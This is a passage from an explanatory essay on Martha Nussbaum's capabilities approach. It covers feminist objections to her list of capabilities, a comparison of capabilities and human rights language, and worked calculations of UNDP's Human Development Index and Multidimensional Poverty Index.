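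Nussbaum judges rich countries as well as poor ones. She prefers the Indian Constitution to a common reading of the American one because it states rights positively, allows affirmative action for women and lower castes, and now reserves a third of the seats on village councils for women. In a passage from *Sex and Social Justice* (1999), reproduced in the blog post *Friday Feminist Martha C Nussbaum* (2010), she says that hasty judgements about distant traditions are a legacy of colonialism and that people are right to be suspicious of them. She adds that both Western and non-Western traditions do women serious injustice.

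Nussbaum's distinction between justifying the list and imposing it addresses the fear that the list is a pretext for invasion. It helps less with milder pressure. If a donor used the list to decide which governments to fund, governments seeking money would have a reason to praise it whatever they thought of it.

These criticisms don't make any item on the list false. A woman in Nigeria or India can use the list to challenge her own government, whoever wrote it. But Nussbaum loses some of her authority to say that the list represents everyone. She listened to women in India and changed her mind, but she alone decided which of their points should change the list. The dialogue Truong wants would give those women a share in that decision.

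## Why have some feminists objected to the list?

Nussbaum wrote *Women and Human Development* largely to show what governments owe women, and she built it around two women she met in India, Vasanti and Jayamma. Several feminists who want much the same things for such women as she does have criticized her list. Some object to what it contains or leaves out, but more object to how she arrived at it.

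### Vasanti and Jayamma

Vasanti is the woman from Gujarat who left a violent husband and whose loan from SEWA freed her from depending on her brothers. Nussbaum's introduction to the book, *Feminism and International Development*, adds that the husband had a vasectomy because the local government paid men to have one, then spent the money on alcohol. Vasanti therefore had no children to support her, and she had never learned to read. When Nussbaum met her, she was earning 500 rupees a month edging saris and spent much of her time helping other battered women go to the police.

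Jayamma, who lived in Kerala, carried 500 to 700 bricks a day on her head for about 45 years and never earned more than five rupees a day. Men started with the same work but moved on to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, lighter jobs that paid up to twice as much and that women never had the chance to learn. Jayamma's husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children and did all the housework too. After he died, officials refused her a widow's pension because she had able-bodied sons, although they refused to support her.

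India's constitution already gave both women the same rights as men, but Nussbaum wanted a standard for identifying what they still lacked. National income per head doesn't show who earns the money or who does the housework, and adaptive preferences can distort a survey of satisfaction. Under the list, Jayamma has a claim to seek work on equal terms with men whether or not she complains.

Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* also describes severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh. Their village had no reliable clean water, but until a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus, "We are cleaner now."

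Jayamma is a less clear case of adaptation. The chapter on adaptive preferences says she seemed to have no sense that anyone was wronging her. But according to the introduction, she felt she had a bad deal and saw no way of changing it. She also refused to become a domestic servant, because that would ally her with "a class that is your enemy". So she may have worked out that protest would achieve nothing.

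Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, disputes the common argument that adaptive preferences make preference-based measures of well-being untenable. Someone who takes the best option available may still want a better one, and a measure that counted everything she wants would show that she lacks it. This argument works well for Jayamma, who presumably would have liked the men's wages, but less well for women who don't know that they are malnourished.

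### Objections to what is on the list

Feminists' complaints about particular items on the list tend to be about priorities. Hardly any feminist denies that women should be safe from violence or able to own land. The philosopher Susan Wolf, whom Kao quotes in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, thinks it absurd to worry about people's relationship with nature while they are starving. Kao agrees that governments with little money should be able to set priorities among the ten capabilities. She thinks Nussbaum's feminism is workable but has more trouble with its justification.

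In 2001 the British political theorist Anne Phillips made a deeper objection: a threshold of choice displaces equality. Feminists have usually compared women with men, whereas using a threshold means comparing each woman with a minimum. Suppose every couple in a town is free to divide paid work and housework as it likes, and in nearly every couple the wife goes part-time. All the wives may be above the threshold, but their husbands will have most of the money and the senior jobs.

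Nussbaum can answer part of this, because some items on her list require equality. Jayamma's employer, who kept women out of the better jobs, would fail the test even if he paid her enough to live on. Nussbaum puts off the question of what justice requires above the threshold, saying that no country has yet brought everyone up to it and that doing so would be demanding enough.

That is a sensible order of priorities in a country with many women like Jayamma. But it doesn't help Phillips's couples, and it leaves out inequality between women. Vasanti told Nussbaum that rich women usually take advantage of poor ones. If both groups were above the threshold, the list would barely address the gap between them. Phillips has therefore found a real limit, but it shows that the list is incomplete, not that any item on it is wrong.

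### Whose voices?

Susan Moller Okin was a liberal feminist who had herself criticised minority cultures for their treatment of women, so she did not object to universal standards. In *Poverty, Well-Being, and Gender* (2003), she asked whose views Nussbaum's theory reflects. She thought its rather intellectual picture of a fully human life drew more on Aristotle than on broad knowledge of poor women's lives. The list includes producing literary and musical works of one's own, which a woman who carries bricks for a living would probably not make her first priority.

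Nussbaum replied to Okin in *On Hearing Women's Voices* (2004). She has never claimed that two life stories could justify the list. In *Creating Capabilities* she says the approach also relies on abstract arguments, including some for capabilities Vasanti might not have defended. This position is coherent, but it means that Vasanti's story mostly illustrates the theory, and readers moved by it may give it more weight than it has in the argument.

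Women in India did change Nussbaum's list, most clearly on property. She had neglected property rights partly because her colleagues in American law schools kept invoking them to argue against redistribution. After hearing how much the women wanted land in their own names, she concluded that her thinking had been "muddled".

Nussbaum gives a different account of the item on other species. Scandinavian participants in the project insisted on adding it because they thought that no life without it could be truly human. Some South Asian participants never considered it very important. A few actively disliked animals and thought it romantic to include the item when people were suffering. Nussbaum kept it, though she admits that there is no international consensus on it and that this should lower our confidence in it.

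Nussbaum may have been right to give way to Indian women about land but not to South Asians about animals. Yet in both cases she decided what the disagreement showed, and nothing in her method would have required her to give way to the South Asians.

Consulting more people would answer some of Okin's worry, but the stories of their whole lives can get lost. Gasper (2014), in *Logos, Pathos and Ethos in Martha C. Nussbaum's Capabilities Approach*, points out that this happened when the World Bank's *Voices of the Poor* sorted people's comments into categories. He also thinks that Nussbaum's work since the late 1990s has answered many of her critics, and that its "top-table" style has become much less noticeable.

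### Who decides which answers count?

Jaggar (2006), in *Reasoning about well-being*, argues that both of Nussbaum's justifications for the list covertly rely on Nussbaum's own moral authority. Nussbaum's main argument, from dignity, appeals to intuitions, and her supporting argument appeals to what people want. In both cases, according to Jaggar, Nussbaum herself sets the standard for which intuitions or desires should count.

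According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nussbaum tests theories against secure judgments, such as the judgment that rape damages a person's dignity. If someone's intuitions are mistaken or undeveloped, she turns to people with wide experience who have tested theirs against competing beliefs. This method is reasonable for judging rape, because almost nobody will dispute the result. But when people disagree about whether wives should obey their husbands, Nussbaum has to say whose intuitions are mistaken.

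Nussbaum's treatment of desires gives Jaggar even better evidence. Nussbaum says that a habitual preference *not* to have something on the list "will not count", while "an equally habituated preference to have such things will count". So if two women absorbed their views from their parents, and only one wants the vote, Nussbaum counts that woman's preference and disregards the other's. She uses the list to determine which desires are sound, then uses those desires to help support the list.

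Nussbaum does have some less circular evidence. She argues that people who gain the central capabilities, such as women who learn to read or to stand up to a violent husband, don't want to go back. We can observe this without first assuming that literacy is good. Contact with nature is different, since Nussbaum concedes that people can get used to living with or without it.

She accepts that women return to traditional lives, but says they rarely want to take the choice away from others. Her example is Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil but vehemently opposed compulsory veiling when campaigners asked her to support it.

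Iran is a harder case for Nussbaum, because women there who had lived more freely did seem to campaign for general restrictions. She replies that they are extremely unlikely to have foreseen and wanted the repressive regime that followed. That may well be true of many of them, but she is guessing what other women really wanted, and her guess removes the counterexample, which is the kind of reasoning that worries Jaggar.

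Nussbaum could fairly ask what Jaggar would do instead, since anyone who refuses to count every desire equally needs some standard for choosing among them. Nussbaum also concedes that the list would lose an important political reason in its favour if the vast majority of people, over a long period, did not want these capabilities. Jaggar's criticism is therefore strongest against the claim that informed desire independently confirms the list. It is much weaker against the argument from dignity, which Nussbaum openly presents as her own moral argument.

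### How international is this feminism?

According to the London Review of Books' *Sex and Social Justice*, feminists who dislike men telling them how to live have begun to ask what right they have to tell other women how to live. Nussbaum thinks this self-censorship is no more justified than the silence misogynists impose on women. Hilary Charlesworth, an Australian international lawyer, questioned her position in *Martha Nussbaum's Feminist Internationalism* (2000).

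Jaggar's objection goes beyond the general charge of imperialism. She argues that Nussbaum and Okin unwittingly suggest four misleading things: that local traditions are the main source of harm to women in poor countries, that these traditions developed independently of the West, that Western cultures treat women more justly, and that Western theorists should therefore expose injustice elsewhere.

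The charge is only partly fair to *Women and Human Development*. In it, Nussbaum says that India's criminal law is largely a relic of British rule, and that its Victorian view of women as either modest or depraved is a barrier to equality. She also thinks foreignness is less of an obstacle than class. She writes that people in working-class Indian homes received her more warmly than people in the poor neighbourhood a block from her Chicago office would.

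Jaggar's criticism is stronger on the world economy. In *Liberalism, Development, and Gender*, a 2010 set of replies to her critics, Nussbaum agrees that multinational corporations now help determine whether people get their capabilities, and that bodies like the World Bank must have some of the duties. But she adds that her training hasn't really equipped her to work out these duties. The political theorist Iris Marion Young used to tell her to think more about structure, and Nussbaum would answer that Young should do it.

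Nussbaum also says in these replies that her universalism concerns norms, not experience. She claims that some things are good for all women to have, not that women everywhere are alike. Freedom of religion is universal in this sense, even though people's religions differ. This is a good answer to critics who accuse her of ignoring differences between women, but it does not address Jaggar's point. A theorist can respect every difference between Vasanti and Jayamma and still overlook what a foreign bank or company has done to them.

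Basu (2010), in *Who Secures Women's Capabilities in Martha Nussbaum's Quest for Social Justice*, thinks Western feminist universalism has been presumptuous in condemning non-Western practices. She also wants more attention to social movements, which helped put bans on sex discrimination into several constitutions. Nussbaum accepts that history but remains wary of such movements, because she recalls that American movements against the Vietnam War had "absolutely no awareness of women's issues".

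### Khader's alternative

The philosopher Serene Khader keeps the idea of adaptive preferences but changes what outsiders may conclude from it. In her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she criticizes Nussbaum for relying on examples that seem obviously adaptive without ever saying clearly what makes them so. On Khader's own account, an adaptive preference must be at odds with a person's basic flourishing and formed in conditions that are bad for flourishing. There must also be reason to think that the person would change it if she had better conditions and a chance to think it over.

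On this account, a woman may adapt to one injustice and fight another, so adapting to one doesn't show that she lacks self-respect or can't think for herself. Nussbaum's own examples fit this well. Jayamma put up with unequal pay but fiercely defended her bodily integrity, while Vasanti put up with beatings for years.

An outsider's suspicion that a preference is adaptive is therefore only a reason to talk to the person who holds it. A development worker who met Jayamma at the kiln would have to ask why she tolerated the wages. The worker might learn that the job was regular, unlike farm or construction work, and that Jayamma could take her children along. Jayamma's choice would then look like a reasonable trade-off between bad options, and a campaign to raise her self-esteem would be rather insulting.

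Khader still needs some idea of basic flourishing before anyone can suspect that a preference conflicts with it. She wants people from different cultures to work this idea out together and to keep it vague and minimal. Somebody must still decide what it includes, so Jaggar's question still partly applies to her account. But an outsider who gets it wrong is much more likely to find out, because she has to talk to the woman before acting.

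In a later book, *Decolonizing Universalism*, Khader argues that feminists can oppose sexist oppression everywhere without assuming Western liberal ideals. She thinks feminists should judge a practice by whether it subordinates women, and that the best way to reduce that harm may differ from place to place. On her view, feminism does not require women to become independent individuals, give up religion or abandon every traditional role.

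This helps with cases where a woman gains independence without gaining equality. Nussbaum sees in both Vasanti and Jayamma an intense desire for economic self-sufficiency. Earning money helped Vasanti stay away from her husband. But Jayamma earned money for 45 years, and this mainly allowed her husband to stop contributing. A programme that only found paid work for more women in her position might leave them with two jobs. Someone using Nussbaum's list could recognise the problem, since such women would have no time for play and little control over their lives, but someone who already thinks of paid work as liberation is more likely to overlook it.

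### Would discussion justify the list better?

The obvious alternative to Nussbaum deciding what belongs on the list is for people to decide together. Her main reply is that leaving entitlements to local debate would keep women under the control of those who already dominate them. She says that any group can contain differences of power, and that giving rights to the group often strengthens its most powerful members. This is one reason she assigns entitlements to individuals, though she supports group remedies such as affirmative action where they help individuals gain those entitlements.

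The philosopher Chad Kleist tries to address both Nussbaum's concern and Jaggar's. He accepts the ten capabilities but would justify them through discourse ethics, the view associated with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could accept it in free and equal discussion. Kleist adds that taking part in such discussions also develops two of the capabilities, practical reason and affiliation. His example is SEWA.

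Kleist draws several tests for a global ethic from Jaggar's critique, including that the theory should be open to revision and that its defenders should be critical of themselves as well as of the theory. His proposal does better than Nussbaum's on revision, because a woman who thought an item on the list was wrong could argue for changing it without having to persuade Nussbaum. It also gives participants more opportunities to criticize themselves, since others can point out what they have missed, though they may not listen.

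Jaggar's concern with unequal power is harder to answer. A free and equal discussion already requires some capabilities, as Claassen said of democracy. Nussbaum goes further and argues that any procedure we could accept contains so many of the values on the list that it can't be an independent way of reaching them. She also thinks Habermas gets the order wrong when he justifies women's freedom from abuse as a precondition for taking part in politics, since abuse would be just as wrong if a woman had no interest in politics.

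Nussbaum illustrates the limits of procedures with "Haimanti", a story by the Bengali writer Rabindranath Tagore. A young husband loves and respects his wife, whom his family mistreats. A doctor warns that she will become very ill unless she gets away from them. The husband's father refuses to let her go, and the husband obeys, although he could easily have taken her away, and she dies. Nussbaum observes that in a sense he treated her as an equal, because he thought that tradition bound them both. But he reasoned without consulting her. A discussion of the kind Kleist wants would have let Haimanti speak for herself, and Nussbaum agrees that Haimanti's preferences would clearly support the list.

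SEWA's training for future leaders supports Kleist's claim that people can develop capabilities by talking to each other. On the first day, each woman learns to look straight at the group leader and say her own name, which many find difficult. The organisation films the women so that they get used to seeing themselves. However, the training relied on the trainers' prior judgement that women ought to be able to speak up, which the discussion did not have to establish.

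SEWA's members are also all women, which makes it easier for them to talk freely. But the list imposes duties on men and employers too, and discourse ethics requires a norm to be acceptable to everyone it affects. So Jayamma's employer would have to take part in the discussion, and she might be afraid to disagree with him because she needed the job.

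## Do capabilities cross cultures more easily than human rights?

In her 2003 article, Nussbaum says that many people connect rights with the European Enlightenment, whereas people in every culture ask what they are able to do and what opportunities they have. So when we talk about capabilities, she writes, "we do not even give the appearance of privileging a Western idea". Jayamma's employer, for example, could have dismissed talk of women's rights as foreign, but he would have found it harder to dismiss a question about what Jayamma was able to do on the same grounds.

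Nussbaum doesn't accept that rights are Western, and she agrees with Sen that the ideas behind them have roots in many traditions. Sen points out that the Mughal emperor Akbar was legislating for religious freedom in India while the Inquisition was still active in Europe. The philosopher Giordano Bruno was burned at the stake in Rome in 1600. Nelson Mandela wrote that he learned about democracy as a boy from meetings at the local regent's house, where both chiefs and subjects could speak, though he added that women counted as second-class citizens. Nussbaum therefore proposes to avoid an argument she thinks her side could win. The argument continues, and Subedi (2025) asks again whether human rights and other "Western values" really originated in the West.

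Nussbaum also prefers capabilities because she thinks they make rights more precise. This could be true even if nobody found the word "capability" easier to accept.

### When does a woman have the vote?

In *Capabilities and Human Rights*, Nussbaum (1997) says that a state has secured a right only when people can actually exercise it, which takes both abilities in the person and suitable conditions around her. If a woman's husband threatens to beat her for leaving the house, Nussbaum would say she has only a nominal right to vote, even where the law lets every adult vote. She may be able to choose between the candidates, but she can't safely get to the polling station.

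No official has done anything to stop her. On a common view, which Nussbaum calls neoliberal, a government secures people's rights by not interfering with them, so the state has already given this woman everything it owes her. Nussbaum thinks the state also has to protect her from her husband.

Nussbaum finds the same contrast in two constitutions. The First Amendment to the US Constitution begins "Congress shall make no law", and the Fourteenth lists things that no state may do. This wording leaves it unclear whether a private employer or the market can violate rights. Article 19 of the Indian Constitution reads "All citizens shall have the right to freedom of speech and expression", and Nussbaum says interpreters have usually taken such phrases to cover obstacles created by private people too.

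However, the way judges and governments read a constitution seems to matter at least as much as its wording. Nussbaum complained in 1997 that India's constitution was full of guarantees without effective action behind them. The constitution promised women equality, but most of the religious legal systems that made up India's civil law still treated the sexes unequally, and judges had struck down very few of those rules. In a conference paper, Nussbaum (2009) argues that the American constitutional tradition once embraced significant elements of the capabilities approach and later retreated from them.

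The Indian Constitution also states its promises as rights. The comparison therefore supports a demanding idea of rights over a weak one, and someone could hold the demanding idea without using the word "capability". Still, asking what people can actually do is a good way to stop officials from being satisfied with merely passing a law.

Nussbaum is right that capabilities can make rights more precise, but that precision makes agreement across cultures harder. A government that willingly declares women's right to vote might strongly object to sending police into a home to make sure that a woman is able to use it.

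### What rights language keeps

Nussbaum wants to keep rights. She calls her approach "a species of a human rights approach" in *Human Rights and Human Capabilities* (2007) and describes capabilities and rights as complementary in *Capabilities, Entitlements, Rights* (2011).

Nussbaum wants to keep the idea of an urgent claim. In one sense, the threatened woman has a right to vote even though her country hasn't secured it, because she is entitled to it regardless of what anyone has done so far. Saying that she has a right to vote, and not just that she cannot vote, means that other people owe her something.

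Sen (2004) makes a similar distinction in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*. Freedoms describe a person's condition, while rights are claims on others who could affect that condition. A freedom can count as a human right only if it is important enough and other people can influence it. Freedom from assault meets both conditions. Freedom from phone calls by neighbours one detests isn't important enough, and the freedom to achieve tranquillity is too hard for others to provide.

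A right doesn't always specify who must act. Sen borrows Kant's idea of "imperfect obligations", which are real duties that nobody has specified exactly. Anyone who could do something effective to prevent a violation must seriously consider doing it, though other duties may come first. A neighbour who hears the husband's threats can't dismiss them as none of her business. Her duty is rather vague, but the bare statement that a woman lacks a capability doesn't establish even that.

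Nussbaum gets around the problem by calling her ten capabilities entitlements, which brings back much of what people mean by rights. She also uses the word itself, so an official who objects to "rights" would still find it in her list. The tenth item includes "the right of political participation", property rights and the right to seek employment. In 1997 she explained that she had increasingly used such language, partly to connect the list with international human rights documents and partly to show its links with liberal theories.

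Rights language also emphasises choice. A right to worship suggests that people decide for themselves whether to worship. Nussbaum's theory leaves them that choice too, but she accepts that a theory of capabilities need not. Some Catholic natural-law thinkers, for example, would let governments promote functioning directly. A ruler could then claim to be developing his people's capabilities while telling them how to live.

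### A correct verdict from an unfair trial

Sen argues in his 2005 article that some human rights are not rights to capabilities. He separates the opportunities a person has from the process by which things happen to her. If a woman has decided to go out for the evening and the authorities then order her to leave the house, she does what she wanted, but they have still violated her freedom by forcing her.

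Sen thinks capabilities aren't enough to judge whether a procedure was fair, because they describe how well off individuals are. He applies this to criminal trials. Suppose that a man committed a burglary, and that the judge refuses to hear his lawyer and sends him to prison for a year. A fair trial would have produced the same verdict and sentence, so the man's opportunities over the next year are no worse. The judge has still violated his right to a fair trial.

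One could say the burglar lacked a capability, the opportunity to defend himself, but having that opportunity wouldn't guarantee him a fair trial. If the judge secretly writes the verdict and then lets the lawyer speak for an hour, the burglar has had his opportunity but still lacks an impartial judge, which he can't provide for himself.

In *Capabilities and human rights*, another part of her book, Robeyns discusses Linda Barclay's similar argument that protection from discrimination can't be a capability, because people don't choose whether others discriminate against them. Robeyns answers that not suffering discrimination is a functioning. One could also call "having an impartial judge" a functioning, but we would still need a standard of fair procedure to tell whether the burglar had it. So Sen seems right that capabilities are not enough, and Robeyns agrees that a theory of human rights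 must also address fair processes.

Sen's other example is less of a problem for Nussbaum. Women tend to live longer than men when both receive the same care. If a hospital cared only about giving everyone an equal capability to live long, it might give men more attention than women with the same illness, which would be unfair to the women. Nussbaum asks for a threshold, not equal lifespans, so she has no reason to recommend this. But although her list includes protection from unwarranted search and seizure, it omits a fair trial, which the Universal Declaration guarantees and which a dissident in prison may need more than anything else.

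### Do people object to the word or to the content?

Robeyns gives a practical version of Nussbaum's cross-cultural argument. In some countries, people see "human rights" as a colonial term and suspect the West of using it to dominate them. A campaigner there could argue for the same things but call them capabilities. This is sensible advice where people distrust the term, but surveys suggest that most people don't share this suspicion.

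Human Rights Watch (2018) reported an Ipsos survey of 23,249 people in 28 countries, in which 73% said that people are born with human rights and 14% disagreed. Agreement was 92% in Turkey and 85% in China, compared with 52% in Poland and 48% in Belgium. Ipsos runs this survey online, so in countries such as China it mostly reaches educated people in cities. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that human rights appeal mainly to Westerners.

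Ron and colleagues (2017) surveyed people in India, Mexico, Morocco and Nigeria for their book *Taking Root*. Most supported human rights and did not see them as a tool of foreign powers. People can support human rights and still distrust the governments that invoke them. In a 30-country poll featured in Open Society Foundations' *Barometer in Context* (2023), more than 70% said that human rights reflect their values, according to the news site Western Standard. But the report also warns that people in the global South doubt the reasons given for sanctions against them. If a Western government cited capabilities to justify the same sanctions, they would probably doubt that reason too.

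Another problem with the term "human rights" may be that many people seldom hear it. OpenGlobalRights' *The struggle for a truly grassroots human rights movement* describes polls in Mexico, Colombia, Morocco and India, countries the researchers chose because they expected human rights ideas to have spread unusually well there. The researchers found rights to be more "toproots" than grassroots, and differences within countries to be at least as much of a challenge as differences between regions. A plain question about what a woman is able to do might make sense to someone who has never met a human rights worker. But the phrase "central capabilities" isn't widely known either. In Mchinji, where *ufulu* means both "freedom" and "right", the distinction between the two vocabularies may even disappear in translation.

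These polls don't compare the two wordings. In a fair test, researchers would ask half of a sample whether every woman has a human right to refuse sex with her husband, and the other half whether every woman should be able to refuse. Without such evidence, the claim that capability wording gets more agreement is a plausible guess.

The behaviour of governments seems to support Nussbaum only weakly. She notes that almost all nations, including China, now publish their own human development reports. China's government still denounces many of the rights in the Universal Declaration as "Western", according to the Munich Security Conference, although a Chinese representative sat on the committee that drafted it. But a human development report doesn't bind a government to anything, and many governments protested when UNDP ranked countries by freedom.

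Kao doubts that talking about capabilities instead of human rights gains very much. She expects people who object to universal norms to object to capabilities as well. She adds that people who object to the content of human rights will find even more to object to in Nussbaum's list, since it extends to animals and the natural world.

Bodily integrity shows why Kao is probably right. Few governments would reject the phrase, but they disagree about whether it covers sexual assault within marriage or choice in reproduction. If a legislator thinks that a husband cannot rape his wife, his belief doesn't depend on the word "right", so telling him that she should be "able to refuse" will not change his mind. Nor will the new wording persuade a Catholic who believes that abortion kills a human being.

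People can keep Western philosophy out of human rights without adopting the vocabulary of capabilities. In *Minimalism About Human Rights*, the philosopher Joshua Cohen argues that human rights can be stated without tying them to any religion or moral theory, and without reducing them to protection from violence. He cites Maritain's view of the Universal Declaration in support, as Nussbaum does for her own list.

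### Treaties, courts and movements

Human rights also have institutions behind them. Robeyns points out that many people from around the world drafted the human rights treaties, and that activists in many countries already use them, often very effectively. Most people who know of the capabilities approach associate it with Sen and Nussbaum. Robeyns concludes that one thinker's theory of capabilities could never have the same political influence. Treaties also give a better answer to Jaggar's complaint that Nussbaum relies on her own authority, although governments can leave people out of negotiations too.

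People outside Europe have also adapted rights for their own purposes. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives rights to peoples as well as individuals and includes duties to family and community, which partly answers the complaint that rights are only for individualists. OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights are still in demand* draws on fieldwork in Haiti, Kenya and Sri Lanka, where people facing state violence quickly appealed to human rights. Someone whose son has disappeared into police custody has good reason to prefer the language of rights, because courts and journalists already recognise it.

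Governments can ratify a treaty with reservations about parts of it. Kao describes Muslim-majority countries that ratified UN conventions on condition that they be interpreted according to Sharia. The United States reserved the power to execute people for crimes they committed as juveniles, a practice its Supreme Court ended in 2005. Kao thinks that letting each nation interpret Nussbaum's list would be no improvement. It might be worse, because a government that makes a reservation at least states publicly what it refuses to do, and critics can quote it. A government that endorsed "bodily integrity" in general terms would not have to admit refusing anything.

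Capability language might also meet less resistance because it has been a less effective way to accuse governments. Sen observes that "naming and shaming" governments over human rights puts them on the defensive, which helps explain why some of them dislike the term. If campaigners used capabilities to accuse governments just as effectively, those governments would probably soon call capabilities Western too, and they could point out that Nussbaum took many of her ideas from Aristotle and Marx.

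Capabilities and human rights can work together, though. In *Specifying and Justifying a Basic Capability Set*, Vizard (2007) proposes using international human rights standards to choose and justify a list of capabilities and the duties that go with them. Such a list would have more political authority than a philosopher's, but it would have the same gaps as the law. For example, the UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women didn't explicitly mention violence. Nussbaum put safety from domestic violence on her list partly because feminists had complained that human rights neglected what happens at home.

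Robeyns describes how Tania Burchardt and Vizard drew on both capabilities and human rights to design a framework that Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission uses for monitoring. Capabilities are well suited to monitoring. A treaty can establish that a woman has a claim to vote, and an inspector can find out whether her government has met that claim by asking whether she can safely leave the house.

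## What does the worldwide use of capability-based indices show?

Governments that dislike being judged on human rights often don't mind being measured on health and schooling. UNDP publishes a Human Development Index (HDI) for nearly every country. Since 2010 it has also published a Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI), which counts the deprivations a household suffers at the same time. Both indices come from the capabilities approach, but whether their use shows that most of the world accepts the approach depends on how much of it they contain and why governments use them.

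### One number to compete with GNP

Mahbub ul Haq, a former finance minister of Pakistan, thought governments paid far too much attention to gross national product (GNP). Around 1990, Saudi Arabia's income per head was about 15 times Sri Lanka's, yet a smaller share of Saudi adults could read.

Haq asked Sen, a friend since their student days, to help him design an alternative. Sen later recalled doubting whether so crude an index was worth making. Haq replied that they needed a measure "of the same level of vulgarity" as GNP, a single number that better reflected how people live. A long table of statistics would have been more accurate, but few politicians would have read it. Sen eventually admitted that Haq was right.

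The first HDI, which combined life expectancy, adult literacy and income, appeared in UNDP's *Human Development Report 1990*. Haq's team prepared the report, and the foreword says that the team's views are not necessarily those of UNDP's member governments. UNDP therefore started ranking countries without first getting their governments to agree on what mattered.

### Calculating the HDI

The current HDI covers health, education and standard of living, using four indicators. UNDP sets a minimum and a maximum for each indicator and works out how far a country has got from one to the other:

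index = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) work through the figures for Benin in 2023:

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | Benin | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 | 60.8 | 0.628 |
| Years of schooling a child can expect | 0 | 18 | 10.4 | 0.578 |
| Average years of schooling among adults | 0 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.213 |
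| National income per head (dollars, adjusted for prices) | 100 | 75,000 | 3,806 | 0.550 |

For income, UNDP takes the natural logarithm of all three numbers before applying the formula, because an extra dollar adds less to a rich person's capabilities than to a poor person's. Doubling a country's income per person from $2,000 to $4,000 adds about 0.105 to its income index, the same as doubling it from $20,000 to $40,000, but income above $75,000 adds nothing.

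The two schooling figures average 0.396. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three dimensions, which means multiplying them together and taking the cube root:

HDI = (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

That puts Benin in UNDP's "low" group, which covers values below 0.550. An ordinary average would have given 0.525. The geometric mean is lower because it penalises uneven results, and Benin does much worse on schooling than on health.

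Even with the penalty, a gain in one dimension can make up for a loss in another. Benin's HDI would stay the same if life expectancy fell by five years and average income rose to about $6,300, an exchange Nussbaum would not accept.

### Counting deprivations together

Because the HDI uses national averages, it cannot show whether the people who lack schooling are also the ones who lack food. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised a method that can, because it begins with each household. The global MPI applies this method to the ten indicators that Alkire and Selden (2026), in *Multidimensional Poverty in Least Developed Countries*, describe:

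| Dimension | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Health | any member with available data is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Health | a child has died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Education | no member has completed six years of schooling | 1/6 |
| Education | a child who should be in the first eight classes is not at school | 1/6 |
| Living standards | it has no electricity | 1/18 |
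| Living standards | it has no improved source of water within a 30-minute round trip | 1/18 |
| Living standards | it has no improved toilet of its own | 1/18 |
| Living standards | it cooks with solid fuel, such as wood or dung | 1/18 |
| Living standards | its roof, walls or floor are not durable | 1/18 |
| Living standards | it owns at most one item from a list that includes a radio, a phone and a bicycle | 1/18 |

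A household's score is the sum of the weights of its deprivations, and everyone in the household gets that score. People are multidimensionally poor if their score is one third or more.

In an invented family of five, nobody has completed six years of school. They cook with wood, share a toilet with neighbours and walk 40 minutes round trip to fetch water. Their score is 1/6 + 3/18, or exactly one third, so they count as poor. If they bought a gas stove, their score would drop to 5/18 and they would no longer count as poor, although the other three deprivations would remain.

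Now suppose they live in a village of 20 people. A family of four has a score of one half, another family of five has a score of one sixth, and a family of six has no deprivations at all. Nine of the 20 villagers are poor, so the incidence of poverty (H) is 45%. The intensity (A) is the average score among the poor:

A = (5 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/2) ÷ 9 = 0.407

The MPI is incidence multiplied by intensity, or 0.45 × 0.407 = 0.183. The second family of five is below the cutoff, so its deprivations don't count.

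If the family of four gets electricity, all nine people are still poor, but the MPI falls to 0.172 because that family's poverty is less intense. A government judged only on the number of poor people would have no reason to connect that family and would do better to buy the first family a stove.

### The 2026 results

UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (October 2026) reported that 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries were multidimensionally poor. More than half of those poor people were children. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 51.4% of people were poor.

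UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the number of people counted as poor by the global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) rose by 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis, the first increase since the index began in 2010. But only 13 countries had new surveys. In the other 95, updated population estimates alone added 15.8 million people to the total. In Angola and Zambia, the share of people in poverty fell, but the number still rose because the population grew so fast. In Nigeria, both the share and the number rose in the 2020s. The global increase therefore doesn't mean that life got harder in most countries. Of the 89 countries with data over time, 33 have halved their MPI in less than 15 years.

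The HDI has nearly stopped rising. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, the global figure increased by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 annually before 2020. This was the slowest progress on record outside the pandemic years. At this pace, the world would reach "very high" human development (0.800) around 2060, not 2030 as UNDP had previously projected.

The same report introduced a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories that measures whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded. Countries with low human development score almost the same on average as those with very high human development (0.62 and 0.61). People in poorer countries do less damage to the climate, while richer countries protect more habitat.

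This is the first of these indices to come near Nussbaum's item on other species, though the match is still loose. UNDP's *The Nature Relationship Index* (2026) explains that the indicator for urban open space measures whether people can reach a public space, even if nothing grows there. The figures for protected habitat don't consistently include Indigenous lands and waters, so land that a community has cared for over many generations may not count. The index also doesn't measure how connected people feel to nature, which mattered most to many of the Yawuru.

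### How much of the list do the indices cover?

Hsu, Tapia and colleagues (2026) call the HDI a "multidimensional capabilities index" in *Human Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a presentation for national statisticians. The technical notes more precisely describe each dimension as a proxy for capabilities. Life expectancy and years of schooling are averages of what people have achieved, so they measure functionings, while income is only a means.

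This matters less than it might seem for most of what the two indices cover. Some people choose to fast, but hardly anyone chooses to let a child become malnourished, so a malnourished child's family almost certainly lacked the capability to feed the child. Nussbaum herself wants children to go to school whether or not they would choose to.

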